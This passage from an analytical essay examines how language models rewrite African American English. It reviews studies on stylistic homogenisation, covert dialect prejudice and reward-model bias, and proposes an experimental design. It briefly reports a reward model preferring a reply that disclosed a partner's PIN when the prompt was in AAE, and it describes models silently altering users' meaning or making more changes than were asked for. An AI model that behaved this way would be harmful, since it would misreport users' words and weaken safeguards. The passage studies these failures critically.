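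The objection is therefore correct about the penalties, but it doesn't favour either alternative. A model that always returned SAE would leave the manager's prejudice in place and take away the employee's option of defying it, while one that always kept the dialect would make the employee bear the penalties of a protest they might not want to join. When both options have drawbacks, people are usually better off choosing for themselves than having a software company choose. They also differ in how much each drawback matters to them. An employee about to retire, for example, may care very little what the manager thinks.

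The objection does limit what anyone can infer from users' choices. AAE speakers might accept SAE edits because they like them or because they expect to be punished for using AAE. If most accept the edits, a developer could mistake this for a preference for SAE and stop offering anything else. Asking users directly what they want from a writing tool is a better method, though fear of penalties can influence those answers too.

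Franz and colleagues want to make choices of this kind better informed. They propose that teachers explain the debate about Black language openly, show students professional writing that uses it, such as Tressie McMillan Cottom's essays, and have students explain their language choices in a cover letter to each assignment. They also hope that students will move beyond writing mainstream English just to get ahead. A teacher has months to make that case and hear the students' replies, but a chatbot has no information about the employee's manager, so it would be presumptuous for it to urge the employee to be braver.

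### Asking about dialect or correcting it silently

Asking about dialect is itself a burden. The SAE-speaking colleague who asks for a professional email just gets the email, while the employee also gets a question about grammar. Over forty emails, that question may become a steady reminder that somebody might object to how they talk. The model may also guess wrongly, since people who aren't Black say "ain't nobody" too. A user who reads the question as a guess about their race could reasonably resent it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Some Guidelines for Respecting Language Diversity in Writing* warns teachers that a response to someone's writing can confirm a sense of alienation, and a clumsy question could well do that.

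If a model corrects dialect without asking, users have no question to answer, but they have to find and undo the changes themselves. One young Black participant in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) said of autocorrect changing the slang in texts to friends, "I'd have to go back and change that". Another said a colleague didn't feel comfortable using AAE with ChatGPT because it often failed to recognise it. These complaints are about texting and chatting, and the first participant called the problem only "a little inconvenient". The consequences can be more serious in a work email, where a user who misses the change from "be" to "is" may send the manager a false report.

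Asking seems the smaller burden, mainly because a user can ignore a question but can't object to a change they haven't seen. The model can keep that burden small by returning a usable rewrite right away, with a short note underneath that asks about "be" and "didn't nobody" without commenting on who writes that way. If the employee replies "always use standard English" or "leave my grammar alone", the model shouldn't need to ask again in later messages. A user who asked for SAE, or only for typo fixes, doesn't need the question. The note would also single people out less if the model added one for every dialect, so that a Glaswegian who writes "the system needs fixed" gets the same choice as the employee.

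## What rewriting by language models removes from a text

Users can decide whether to accept an edit only if they know what it removes. Researchers have begun to measure this by having models revise human-written texts and comparing the versions. Most of this work uses fairly standard English, so it bears on habitual "be" only indirectly, but it shows that a model asked to polish a text can change a lot that the writer never mentioned.

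### How alike rewritten texts become

The largest study is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in Nature Human Behaviour. The part of the study closest to a request to sound professional used 1,000 stories from a creative writing forum on Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro each rewrote the texts under two prompts, one asking for a rephrasing and the other for the best syntax and grammar. GPT-3.5 also rewrote them under ten more prompts, including "Polish", which asked for better overall quality with the same meaning, and "Formalize", which asked for a more formal version with nothing added or removed.

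The researchers gave every text a complexity score, which is the average of five measures. Four of them concern vocabulary, such as how many different words a text contains for its length and how many words it uses only once. The fifth is the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically. The researchers then compared how widely the scores spread around their average (their variance) before and after rewriting. The variance is high when some people write long, winding sentences and others write short, plain ones, and it falls if a model brings everyone to a similar level, whether simple or complex.

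Some change in spread could be due to chance, so the researchers applied Levene's test. It measures how far each text's score is from the middle score of its group, then compares the average distance for the originals with the average for the rewrites.

On the Reddit stories, "Polish" and "Formalize" each cut the variance by 32%. On the abstracts, "Polish" cut it by 22% and "Formalize" by 17%. The 17% result is less certain than its printed p-value of .006 suggests, because the test statistic beside it corresponds to about .05, the usual threshold for significance. Sourati and colleagues summarise the significant reductions as 21–50%, but their tables show reductions from about 2%, when GPT-3.5 rewrote a set of Facebook posts for fluency, to about 64%, when it rewrote speeches from the US Congress in an academic style.

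In a few cases the variance rose. It went up by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The increase was not significant by Levene's test, but a confidence interval for the ratio of the two variances suggested that the increase was real. GPT-3.5 raised the variance of the Facebook posts by 12–15% under three prompts, including one for plain language. Levene's test found a significant difference there, but it doesn't square the distances as the variance does, so a few extreme rewrites could have pushed the variance up while most of the posts became more alike. Rewriting usually narrows the range of styles, but how much depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the kind of text.

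Newer models also reduce variation in style. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories and measured the spread of 58 stylistic features. Claude narrowed the spread of 78% of the features, Gemini 74% and GPT-5.4 60%. Claude's median reduction was 26%, similar to the figures for GPT-3.5.

It is less clear whether published writing has become more uniform for this reason. Sourati and colleagues also tracked nearly 780,000 stories, abstracts and local news articles from 2018 onwards, and the variance of all three declined after ChatGPT's release. The estimated share of AI-written texts helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, so something else must have contributed too.

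### The features that disappear

Van Nuenen gives the more detailed account of what changes. His 300 stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. He had each model revise each story under three prompts: improve the story while preserving its meaning, do the same while also preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply rewrite the story. He compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

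When asked to improve the story, all three models moved each of the 13 markers in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67% and a measure of vocabulary diversity by 53%. One writer's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". In an interview with a health insurance executive, rewriting removed "gonna" and most other signs of speech. The plain request to rewrite had almost the same effect, so the word "improve" did not cause the changes. Sourati and colleagues also found far fewer pronouns, swear words and conversational markers such as "yeah" and "um" after rewriting, and more words for positive emotions.

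A person who asks for a professional email presumably expects to lose "gonna" and "yeah", but nobody in van Nuenen's experiment asked for formality. People who type "improve this" still get a more formal text, and if they wanted a clearer version of a friendly note, the model has changed more than they asked. Speech-like texts changed most. The effect on contractions was about ten times as large in the oral histories as in fairly formal written recollections. AAE in a casual work message is often close to speech, so it would probably be among the texts that models alter most, though van Nuenen leaves dialect to future research.

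Some of the lost features carried meaning as well as tone. The rewrites used words like "because" and "therefore" less often and abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" more often, though the average effects were moderate. Suppose the agency employee writes "We lose a whole morning every Friday because the system be down". A model might rewrite this as "Recurring system issues have created a challenging situation on Fridays", which sounds more professional but omits the lost morning, so the manager would have less reason to act on it.

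### Guessing the writer from the rewrite

If rewriting removes habits of style, it may also remove clues to who the writer is. Sourati and colleagues tested this with texts whose writers had known traits. They used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, whose age, gender and political party were known, and texts by 2,348 students who had written down their thoughts as they occurred and filled in a personality questionnaire. They also used Facebook posts and reactions to news articles, written by two further groups with measures of moral values and empathy.

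The researchers trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into groups, to predict each trait from the original texts. Some classifiers used word frequencies, and others used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. The researchers then tested each classifier on originals it had not seen and on the models' rewrites of them. They measured performance by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most members of a group and puts few other people in it.

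| Trait | F1 on originals | F1 on rewrites | F1 from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | .351 | .260 | .244 |
| Gender | .694 | .623 | .495 |
| Political party | .664 | .591 | .490 |
| Moral values | .640 | .578 | .521 |
| Personality | .658 | .602 | .514 |
| Empathy | .657 | .603 | .541 |

The scores fell by between .05 and .09. Because the classifiers weren't very good to begin with, these drops removed about 85% of their advantage over guessing for age and between a third and a half for the other traits. The classifiers still did clearly better than chance on those other traits, so a polished text keeps a good deal of information about its author. Rewriting even made authors easier to classify by one trait, the moral value of care. Sourati and colleagues suggest that rewriting might preserve caring language because developers train models to sound caring.

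The study also examined individual clues to traits such as gender and extraversion, with less convincing results. In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, and this difference shrank by more than half in the rewrites. Other links that the researchers describe as weakened hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from .064 to .055. It was no longer statistically significant, but it was already tiny in the original texts.

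On rewritten texts, the classifiers mistook younger authors for older ones, women for men and Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse. The shift was large for age and party and small for gender. Sourati and colleagues conclude that models impose a profile of their own. But for these three traits, the classifiers were trained only on congressional speeches from more than a century of debates, so "older" means closer to the older members of Congress. The errors are therefore weak evidence of how a manager would picture the writer of a polished email.

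A study of native languages gives another reason for caution. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of eight groups a research abstract's authors belonged to from its English. Six groups were native speakers of French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and the other two were speakers of American and British English. This is closer to dialect than anything in the congressional speeches, because the classifiers look for traces of the language community a writer grew up in. The researchers had to infer the groups from authors' names and universities, so some labels are probably wrong.

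Researchers tested classifiers that identify an author's native language on 1,200 computational linguistics abstracts, divided equally between the years before 2016, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. One classifier's F1 fell from .726 in the earliest period to .637 and then .620. Only the first drop was statistically significant. Traces of authors' native languages were apparently fading before ChatGPT, and the researchers point to improvements in machine translation around 2016.

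They then had three models, including GPT-4o, rewrite all the abstracts. F1 fell by .146 to .354, more than it had declined between the earliest and latest periods. It fell by at least .198 even for abstracts from 2023 onwards, some of which had surely been polished with a model already. Utami and Sasano call these figures an upper bound, since few researchers put an entire abstract through a model. One of their three prompts asked only for proofreading and another only for fixes to grammar, spelling and phrasing, which makes the losses more striking. But they report averages over the three prompts, so one can't tell how much proofreading alone removed.

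British English was affected most in some conditions. After GPT-4o rewrote the earliest abstracts, one classifier recognised 11% of the British ones, down from 56%. Rewriting can evidently remove the traces of a dialect that isn't stigmatised. Utami and Sasano think the models push everyone towards American English, and the same classifier did label many more abstracts American after rewriting. But after GPT-4o rewrote the newest abstracts, the other classifier recognised 96% of the Korean ones, while only 22% of those it labelled Korean were Korean. These figures imply that it labelled more than half of all the abstracts Korean. A classifier has to assign unfamiliar text to some group, which is a more likely explanation than GPT-4o making everyone write like a Korean computational linguist. The assigned group may therefore have little to do with how the text would strike a reader.

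The same could be true of the shift towards older, male Democrats, since those classifiers had also learned only from originals. This could even account for part of the loss in F1, because a classifier trained on rewrites might pick up clues that the others missed. It is fairly safe to say that rewriting disrupts the clues to a writer's identity, but which identity the rewritten text suggests instead is much less certain.

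### Meaning scores and habitual "be"

The traits that Sourati and colleagues examined did not include race or dialect, and their measures could miss the loss of a dialect altogether. If a model changed "The intake system be down on Fridays" to "The intake system is down on Fridays", all four vocabulary measures would stay the same, because both sentences have seven words and neither repeats a word. A model could make this change in every message that AAE speakers write without affecting that part of the complexity score.

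Their check on meaning may have a similar gap. They compared embeddings of each text and its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated their similarity at 2.97 out of 3 on average. Van Nuenen used a different embedding model and got lower averages, between 0.84 and 0.90, but unrelated texts scored only 0.22. Both papers conclude from such results that models change style and mostly leave content alone.

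That is probably right about the gist of a story. But an embedding summarises a whole text, and the two sentences about the intake system share a topic and six of their seven words. They would therefore probably score as nearly the same, even though the second can be read as describing a scheduled closure. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested such a pair. If it is correct, a developer who checked rewrites by embedding similarity alone could approve many that misreport what an AAE speaker wrote, so someone who knows the dialect would have to read them.

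### Asking for one's own voice, or editing it back in

When Van Nuenen asked models to preserve the author's voice, the changes were on average 32% smaller, but 85% of them still went in the same direction. The request cut the growth in word length and emotional vocabulary by more than half, but it cut the losses of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it takes away.

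That would be a problem for a user who wants to keep "be", but contractions don't fit the pattern. Models removed them under the general prompt but largely kept them when asked to preserve the voice, and two of the three models added a few. Models may be better at preserving features that people widely recognise as informal than features that nobody consciously notices. People do notice habitual "be", but a model may mistake it for an error, and then asking it to preserve the "voice" might not be enough. The employee would do better to name the form and ask the model to keep it.

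Asking a model to preserve the author's voice can also backfire. One story was about messaging a stranger who had changed their display name to "disgusting trash". Claude, asked to keep the author's voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and a reflection on quiet happiness. The original voice was earnest and a bit clumsy, but the rewrite sounded like an inspirational essay. For a model asked to keep AAE, the comparable mistake would be to caricature the dialect.

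Users can also try to edit a model's text to sound more like their own. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people writing tasks for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. For some tasks, participants wrote the text alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted to include, a model wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. The researchers compared the style of the texts using software that places writing by the same author close together.

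Participants' edits moved the drafts towards their own style more than towards other participants' styles, so the edits did more than make the text sound vaguely human. Yet the edited drafts remained much closer to the model's writing than to what the same person wrote unaided. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to their editor's own prose. Participants didn't notice this gap, and thought their edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone did.

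This could be a warning that people get used to the model's voice and stop noticing it. It could also mean that people are the best judges of what sounds like them, and that the software picks up details they don't care about. We can't tell from the experiment which is right. It also tested drafting rather than rewriting, so Baumler and colleagues' participants had no earlier version of their own to copy from. They invented the details to protect their privacy, and may have cared less than real couples would. Someone whose email comes back too stiff can paste a sentence back in from the original, but only if they notice that something is missing, and these participants seem to have been content with texts that still had traces of the model's style.

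*AI suggestions homogenize writing toward western styles and diminish cultural nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), cited by Sourati and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote with and without AI suggestions that appeared as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western styles. This is good evidence that a model can influence how people from another culture express themselves, but not that it does so when it revises a finished text. Accepting a suggestion affects what a person writes next, whereas someone who asks a model to polish a finished letter has at least decided what the letter is about. Offering a suggestion is also more like continuing a text, a task in which models tend to favour SAE anyway.

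### When losing the cues protects the writer

Most of these researchers treat the loss of identity cues as damage, but a writer who faces prejudice may use a language model to remove those cues. Sourati and colleagues briefly concede that weaker cues could reduce surveillance and discrimination, and the case for this is stronger than their remark suggests. Johnson and VanBrackle's raters saw only the essays, so they would have had no AAE features to penalise if a model had removed them first.

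Rewriting can also benefit authors by making them harder to identify. Van Nuenen tested whether software could match each rewrite to its source among the 300 original stories by style alone. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. An employee who wants to report a negligent manager without being recognised might welcome this, although the facts in the report could still identify them. A Japanese researcher may also prefer that an anonymous reviewer can't tell where the paper comes from.

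But the protection is incomplete. The classifiers still predict every trait better than chance after rewriting, and a rewrite can't hide the writer from a reader who already knows them, as the agency employee's manager does.

Some writers also need the cues that rewriting weakens. Sourati and colleagues mention therapy and customer service, where a reader may have to judge how upset someone is. If a model turns a distressed employee's breathless message to human resources into calm, well-ordered sentences, the message could lose some of its urgency. Protecting people who use the tool may also harm those who don't. Sourati and colleagues worry that employers will favour applicants whose AI-assisted prose meets their expectations over applicants who write well in a less conventional way. As more people hide their dialect, those who still write in AAE become more conspicuous to a prejudiced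 reader.

It's hard to blame any one applicant for that last harm, because the applicant didn't create the prejudice and may need the job. The harm is a stronger objection to a tool that removes people's dialect when they never asked to hide it.

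## How language models judge writers of African American English

A language model might replace "be" in a work message because it associates AAE with lazy or ignorant people, or because nearly all the business letters in its training data were in SAE. The rewrite could look the same either way, but the two causes may need different fixes. Training a model to rate AAE speakers more favourably may not change a pattern it learned from business letters. Researchers have good evidence that some models link AAE with unfavourable traits, but very little on whether this affects their rewriting.

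### Matched guise probing

In a matched guise experiment, people listen to recordings in two dialects, typically made by one speaker, and rate the speaker they think they hear. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), calling it matched guise probing. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a frame that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to "lazy", "intelligent" and other words as the next word.

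For each adjective x, the researchers compared the probabilities after the two versions of a tweet and averaged the result over all n pairs:

q(x) = (1/n) × the sum over all pairs of log [ p(x after the AAE tweet) / p(x after the SAE tweet) ]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the AAE tweet and 0.001 after the SAE one, that pair contributes the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The researchers averaged over nine frames because small changes in wording can alter a model's predictions.

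Pairing the tweets controls for content, since both versions are meant to have the same meaning. The researchers also ran the test on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who use different dialects often write about different things. The two sets of results mostly agreed. The tests covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Hofmann and colleagues took the adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans chose words from a list to describe ethnic groups. GPT-4 linked AAE most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts named Black people instead, its top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers call the associations with AAE covert and the associations with Black people overt. A developer who tested GPT-4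 only with prompts that name a race would have missed the negative associations with AAE.

The models' covert associations most resembled the answers Americans gave in 1933, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that these associations are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments. But the people in those experiments were asked about African Americans by name, so this compares people's overt opinions with models' covert associations. People might also have answered more harshly if they had only heard the dialect.

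### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues also had models match the tweets to 84 occupations. The jobs with the weakest links to AAE, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree. Those with the strongest links included cook, soldier and guard. When the models' results were combined, a stronger link with AAE predicted lower prestige. However, the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), also gives results for each model, and for GPT-3.5 the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The researchers couldn't test it on GPT-4. The evidence for the prestige finding therefore comes from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are older and smaller than the models people now use to rewrite their emails.

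The researchers then had models decide hypothetical trials in which a tweet was the only evidence, and judge whether a tweet's author had a high or low IQ.

| Judgement | All models, AAE | All models, SAE | GPT-4, AAE | GPT-4, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Death rather than life for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Low rather than high IQ | 67.0% | 60.3% | 94.5% | 83.0% |

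These figures show that the dialect a text is written in could change a model's decision about its author. They don't predict real verdicts, because no court would convict someone over a tweet about bad dreams. Some of the gap in death sentences may come from content, since the gap was 8.5 percentage points for unrelated tweets and only 3 for pairs with the same meaning. Two of the smaller models chose death sentences more often for writers of SAE.

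### Testing whether any unusual text has this effect

To check whether models respond badly to any text that departs from SAE, Hofmann and colleagues compared stereotype strength for stories in AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English. Stereotype strength is the average q for the adjectives people applied to African Americans in 1933 minus the average q for the other adjectives. Averaged across models, it was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which was too small to distinguish from zero. RoBERTa was an exception, with similar scores for Indian English (0.046) and AAE (0.053).

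The researchers also damaged the SAE tweets by changing about a quarter of the words at random, so that "My mother" might become "KMy mother". The models found the damaged tweets much harder to predict than the AAE tweets, so the damaged tweets should have scored higher if unfamiliarity were the whole explanation. Instead they scored 0.048, about half the AAE tweets' 0.097. They may have had some effect because random damage sometimes produces forms that AAE also has, such as a missing "is". An invented error, "he am going", had no such effect.

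The experiment closest to the agency employee's message compared phrases that differed in a single grammatical feature, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". The employee's "be down" and the careful rewrite's "is usually down" differ in the same way. Habitual "be" evoked the stereotypes more strongly than any of the other seven features tested.

These short phrases also avoid a weakness of the tweets. In the pair about bad dreams, the SAE translation changes the grammar but also corrects "cus" to "because", and a model that responded only to careless spelling would also seem prejudiced on such pairs. But the comparisons with other dialects, damaged text and single features used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4 responded to AAE in particular.

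Hofmann and colleagues tested whether larger models or training on human feedback reduced the prejudice. Larger models predicted AAE text better but had stronger covert stereotypes. The researchers then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. When the prompts named race, the average favourability of the adjectives linked to Black people rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When only the dialect differed, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, which is not a significant change. The training evidently improved what the model produced about Black people when race was named, but left its associations with their dialect much the same.

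### Results from later models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers have since changed their models and training. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model they call GPT-4.0-mini on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first alone and then next to its translation. The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's d, here the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

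When the three models rated each tweet on its own, they all favoured SAE on nearly every trait. The gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness and below 0.2 for determination. Most gaps grew when the models rated SAE and AAE tweets side by side. DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by 52% on average, and it rated the SAE tweets 3.31 for articulateness and the AAE tweets 1.83. The effect isn't universal, because other versions of LLaMA had smaller gaps than LLaMA-3.1-8B in the side-by-side test.

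This could matter to a job applicant if an employer's model ranks cover letters against one another, or to an employee who pastes in two drafts and asks which is better. But the LLaMA results are hard to compare, because LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to rate about 40% of the tweets when it saw them alone and only 11% when it saw them side by side. Some of the apparent growth could come from the tweets that it rated only in pairs. GPT-4.0-mini's average incoherence rating is higher for the SAE tweets (2.80) than for the AAE tweets (2.22), which contradicts the general pattern Kondapally and colleagues describe and may be a misprint.

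An example in the paper shows how much the paired texts differ apart from dialect. The AAE tweet begins "He up stairs right now", ends with "nite nite" and has no full stop until the end. The SAE translation uses standard spelling and divides the message into three sentences. One model rated the two equally intelligent and polite, but rated the AAE version 5 for incoherence and the SAE version 2. The omission of "is" may have contributed to the AAE version's higher score, but so may the lack of full stops between sentences. This fits the wider results, where some of the largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, the traits that punctuation and spelling would most affect.

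Kondapally and colleagues also labelled the tweets as SAE or AAVE, another name for AAE. In the side-by-side test, the labels widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. The researchers say this contradicts the earlier finding about overt stereotypes, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race rather than a dialect. A model could praise Black people and still give a text labelled AAVE low ratings. Someone who tells a model that a message is in AAE, hoping to protect its grammar, can't assume the label will improve the model's judgement of it.

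A second study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), found smaller effects in later models. It used matched guise probing on ten models that anyone can download. With 260 of the same tweet pairs, it measured the probability of adjectives that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The log probability of negative adjectives averaged 0.154 higher after AAE than after SAE, which makes them about 17% more probable. The difference was in this direction in all ten models for roommates and in nine for neighbours, but for tenants it averaged only 0.032.

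Abdullah and Orji also measured how much the scores changed when only a trivial detail differed, such as whether a person liked red or blue. The dialect differences were only modestly larger. Some opposite descriptions also both became more probable after AAE. For a roommate, "dirty" and "clean" both rose, although "dirty" rose more. If a model consistently associated AAE with negative traits, "clean" should become less probable. The agreement among the ten models is better evidence of prejudice than the size of the effect.

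The study also included Nigerian Standard English, the variety that Nigerian institutions recognise. The models assigned negative adjectives a lower probability after it than after SAE. Abdullah and Orji attribute this partly to prestige, but a language model had written the Nigerian versions from the SAE tweets in a fairly formal style, so the tested models may have been responding to polished writing as much as to a prestigious dialect. As with the tweet about going "nite nite", the effects of dialect and polish are hard to separate unless the texts are equally polished.

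Neither of these 2026 studies includes a leading commercial model from this year. Their results make it less likely that the prejudice disappeared with GPT-4, but they can't show how strong it is in the chatbot the agency employee would use.

### How reward models could favour SAE

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores each reply. They collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, with judgements of which is better, and train the reward model to give the better reply a higher score. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. A preference that the reward model learned by accident can therefore spread to the chatbot.

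Suppose a chatbot in training produces two professional versions of the employee's message, one with "be unavailable" and one with "is usually unavailable". If the reward model consistently scores the second, SAE version higher, training will make the chatbot more likely to write SAE. This could happen even if nobody decided that professional messages must be in SAE and the human judges never saw a message in AAE.

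*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English (AAE). The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and converted them into AAE with software that changed grammar and spelling. All 17 models became less accurate at choosing the better reply, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In the Standard American English version, the reward model preferred a refusal, but after the software removed "is" from the question, it preferred the reply that gave the PIN.

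All 17 reward models also scored the SAE replies higher than the converted ones, with d from 0.44 to 1.03. They still scored SAE replies higher when the prompt was in AAE. However, the converted replies may have scored lower because they read oddly, not because they were in AAE. In an earlier evaluation, AAE speakers had rated the spelling software only 3 out of 5 for naturalness on social media posts, and one converted reply contained "uploat" for "upload".

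Mire and colleagues therefore also tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. On these, six reward models significantly favoured SAE, nine significantly favoured AAE and two had no significant preference. This seriously weakens the claim that reward models generally dislike the dialect. The test is also limited, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, and reward models learn to score replies to prompts. The researchers did not use human-written texts to test the preference for SAE replies to AAE prompts.

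Nobody in the study trained a chatbot with these reward models, so any effect of their scores on a chatbot's rewrites is inferred. A higher score for an SAE rewrite might also be correct if the user wanted SAE, because that version followed the request better. In that case, the score would not be evidence of how the model judges the user.

### Three claims about prejudice and rewriting

People who say language models are prejudiced against AAE may mean that a model rates the writer lower, that it treats the dialect as an error, or that its standard for "professional" writing is defined by contrast with AAE. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

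These studies measure whether a model assigns worse traits or outcomes to the writer of a message in African American English than to the writer of the same message in SAE. Hofmann and colleagues showed that models up to 2023 did this. The later studies support the same finding for several newer models, though less firmly, because the spelling was uneven and the effects were small. In all of these studies, researchers asked the models to make judgements. A request to rewrite a message doesn't ask for an opinion of the writer, and it is unknown whether the same associations influence the rewrite.

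If a model associated the employee's AAE with unreliability, it might add an apology, soften a firm complaint, or turn "nobody told the clients" into a plea for guidance. The employee would then sound more junior, even though the message was in perfect SAE. This is speculation, but such changes would do more damage than the loss of "be", and a user might not notice them.

The claim that models treat AAE as an error has less direct support. We would expect a model that took AAE grammar for mistakes to give low ratings for articulation and high ones for incoherence. We would also expect it to favour SAE even when the user writes in AAE, as six models tended to do in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. But a model may prefer one form without classing the other as wrong, just as a person may prefer "notify" to "tell". The experiment with damaged tweets also suggests that the older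 models distinguished AAE from random errors. To show that a model treats "be" as a mistake, researchers would need to find that it corrects "be" when asked only to correct mistakes.

The third claim is almost entirely an inference. "Professional" was not among the 12 traits that Kondapally and colleagues tested, although they worry that an employer's model could rate AAE users as less professional. The closest evidence is the link between AAE and lower-prestige jobs, but it was not significant for GPT-3.5, the newest model on which the researchers could test it. A model could also learn to write professional English only from examples in SAE, without learning to avoid AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that AAE appears in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. A model could therefore associate office English with SAE because it had seen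 hardly any office English in AAE. That would still be a problem for the employee, but the remedy might be more examples of formal AAE.

### A test that would connect them

None of the experiments by Hofmann, Kondapally, Abdullah, Mire and their colleagues had a model rewrite an AAE message to sound professional. A direct test would have a model do this with matched AAE and SAE messages, then count the edits to each message that weren't needed to make it formal.

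The messages in each pair should differ in dialect and as little else as possible. People who write in both dialects could produce the pairs, using the same standard spelling and punctuation, and other readers who know both could rate the formality of each message. The researchers would drop any pair with unequal ratings. A model could convert SAE messages into AAE more quickly, and *Say It Another Way* (2025) includes a prompt for this. But although the prompt requires the meaning to stay the same, its example changes "I am at the office" to "I be at the office", which turns a statement about now into one about a habit.

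One suitable pair would be "The intake system be down on Fridays, and didn't nobody tell the clients" and "The intake system is usually down on Fridays, and nobody told the clients". Both would continue with the same sentence, such as "I have a list of the people who came in last week". The model would receive each message separately, several times, with the request "make this sound professional". Sourati and colleagues' "Formalize" prompt would be a useful second request because it forbids adding or removing content.

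Editors who know AAE would first write a more formal version of each message in its original dialect, to establish which edits formality needs. They might change "down" to "unavailable" and "tell" to "notify". Any other change by the model would count as an extra edit. The main result would be the average number of extra edits to the AAE messages minus the average for the SAE messages. Subtracting would account for the many changes models make to everyone's writing. Software could help with the counting, and *Finding A Voice* (2025) describes a way to label AAE features with a language model. AAE speakers would need to check the labels, since a model that misreads "be" when rewriting may also misread it when counting.

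More extra edits to AAE would show that the model removes the dialect when formality doesn't require it. They wouldn't show why. Further comparisons could help with that:

| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| The model edits the shared sentence differently, for example by adding an apology, when the message before it is in AAE | The model thinks less of the writer |
| The model changes "be" when the request is only "fix the typos" | The model treats the dialect as an error |
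| The model removes AAE forms but keeps equally informal forms from other dialects, such as the Scottish "needs fixed" | The model's idea of "professional" is defined against AAE |

The sentence that both messages share contains no AAE for the model to correct, so if the model edits it differently in one than in the other, the cause must be the sentence before it. The model might still just be matching a style, so readers who haven't seen the original messages should judge whether the edited sentence makes its writer sound less competent.

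Researchers could also run matched guise probing on the same messages to see whether the models with the strongest covert stereotypes make the most extra edits. A correlation could be misleading, because having little formal AAE in the training data might cause both problems. Reducing the prejudice in one model and testing its rewriting again would be more convincing. Kondapally and colleagues tried something like the first step when they trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the ratings it had given the SAE translation. The gaps shrank for some traits and grew for others, so the method would need to be more reliable to be used in this test. If a better method closed the rating gaps and the model still changed every "be" to "is", prejudice against the writer would be an unlikely explanation for the edits.

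## What Black Americans say they want from writing tools

Even if developers removed a model's prejudice against AAE, they would still need to know what AAE speakers want it to do with their writing. Researchers have asked Black Americans related questions, but about tools that do different things. A tool can correct people unasked, as when a grammar checker underlines "be" in the employee's message. It can also help them sound professional when they request it, or imitate them by writing new sentences in AAE. Someone may welcome one of these and resent another, so a complaint about a chatbot's slang is poor evidence of what that person wants from an email rewrite.

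### Unrequested corrections

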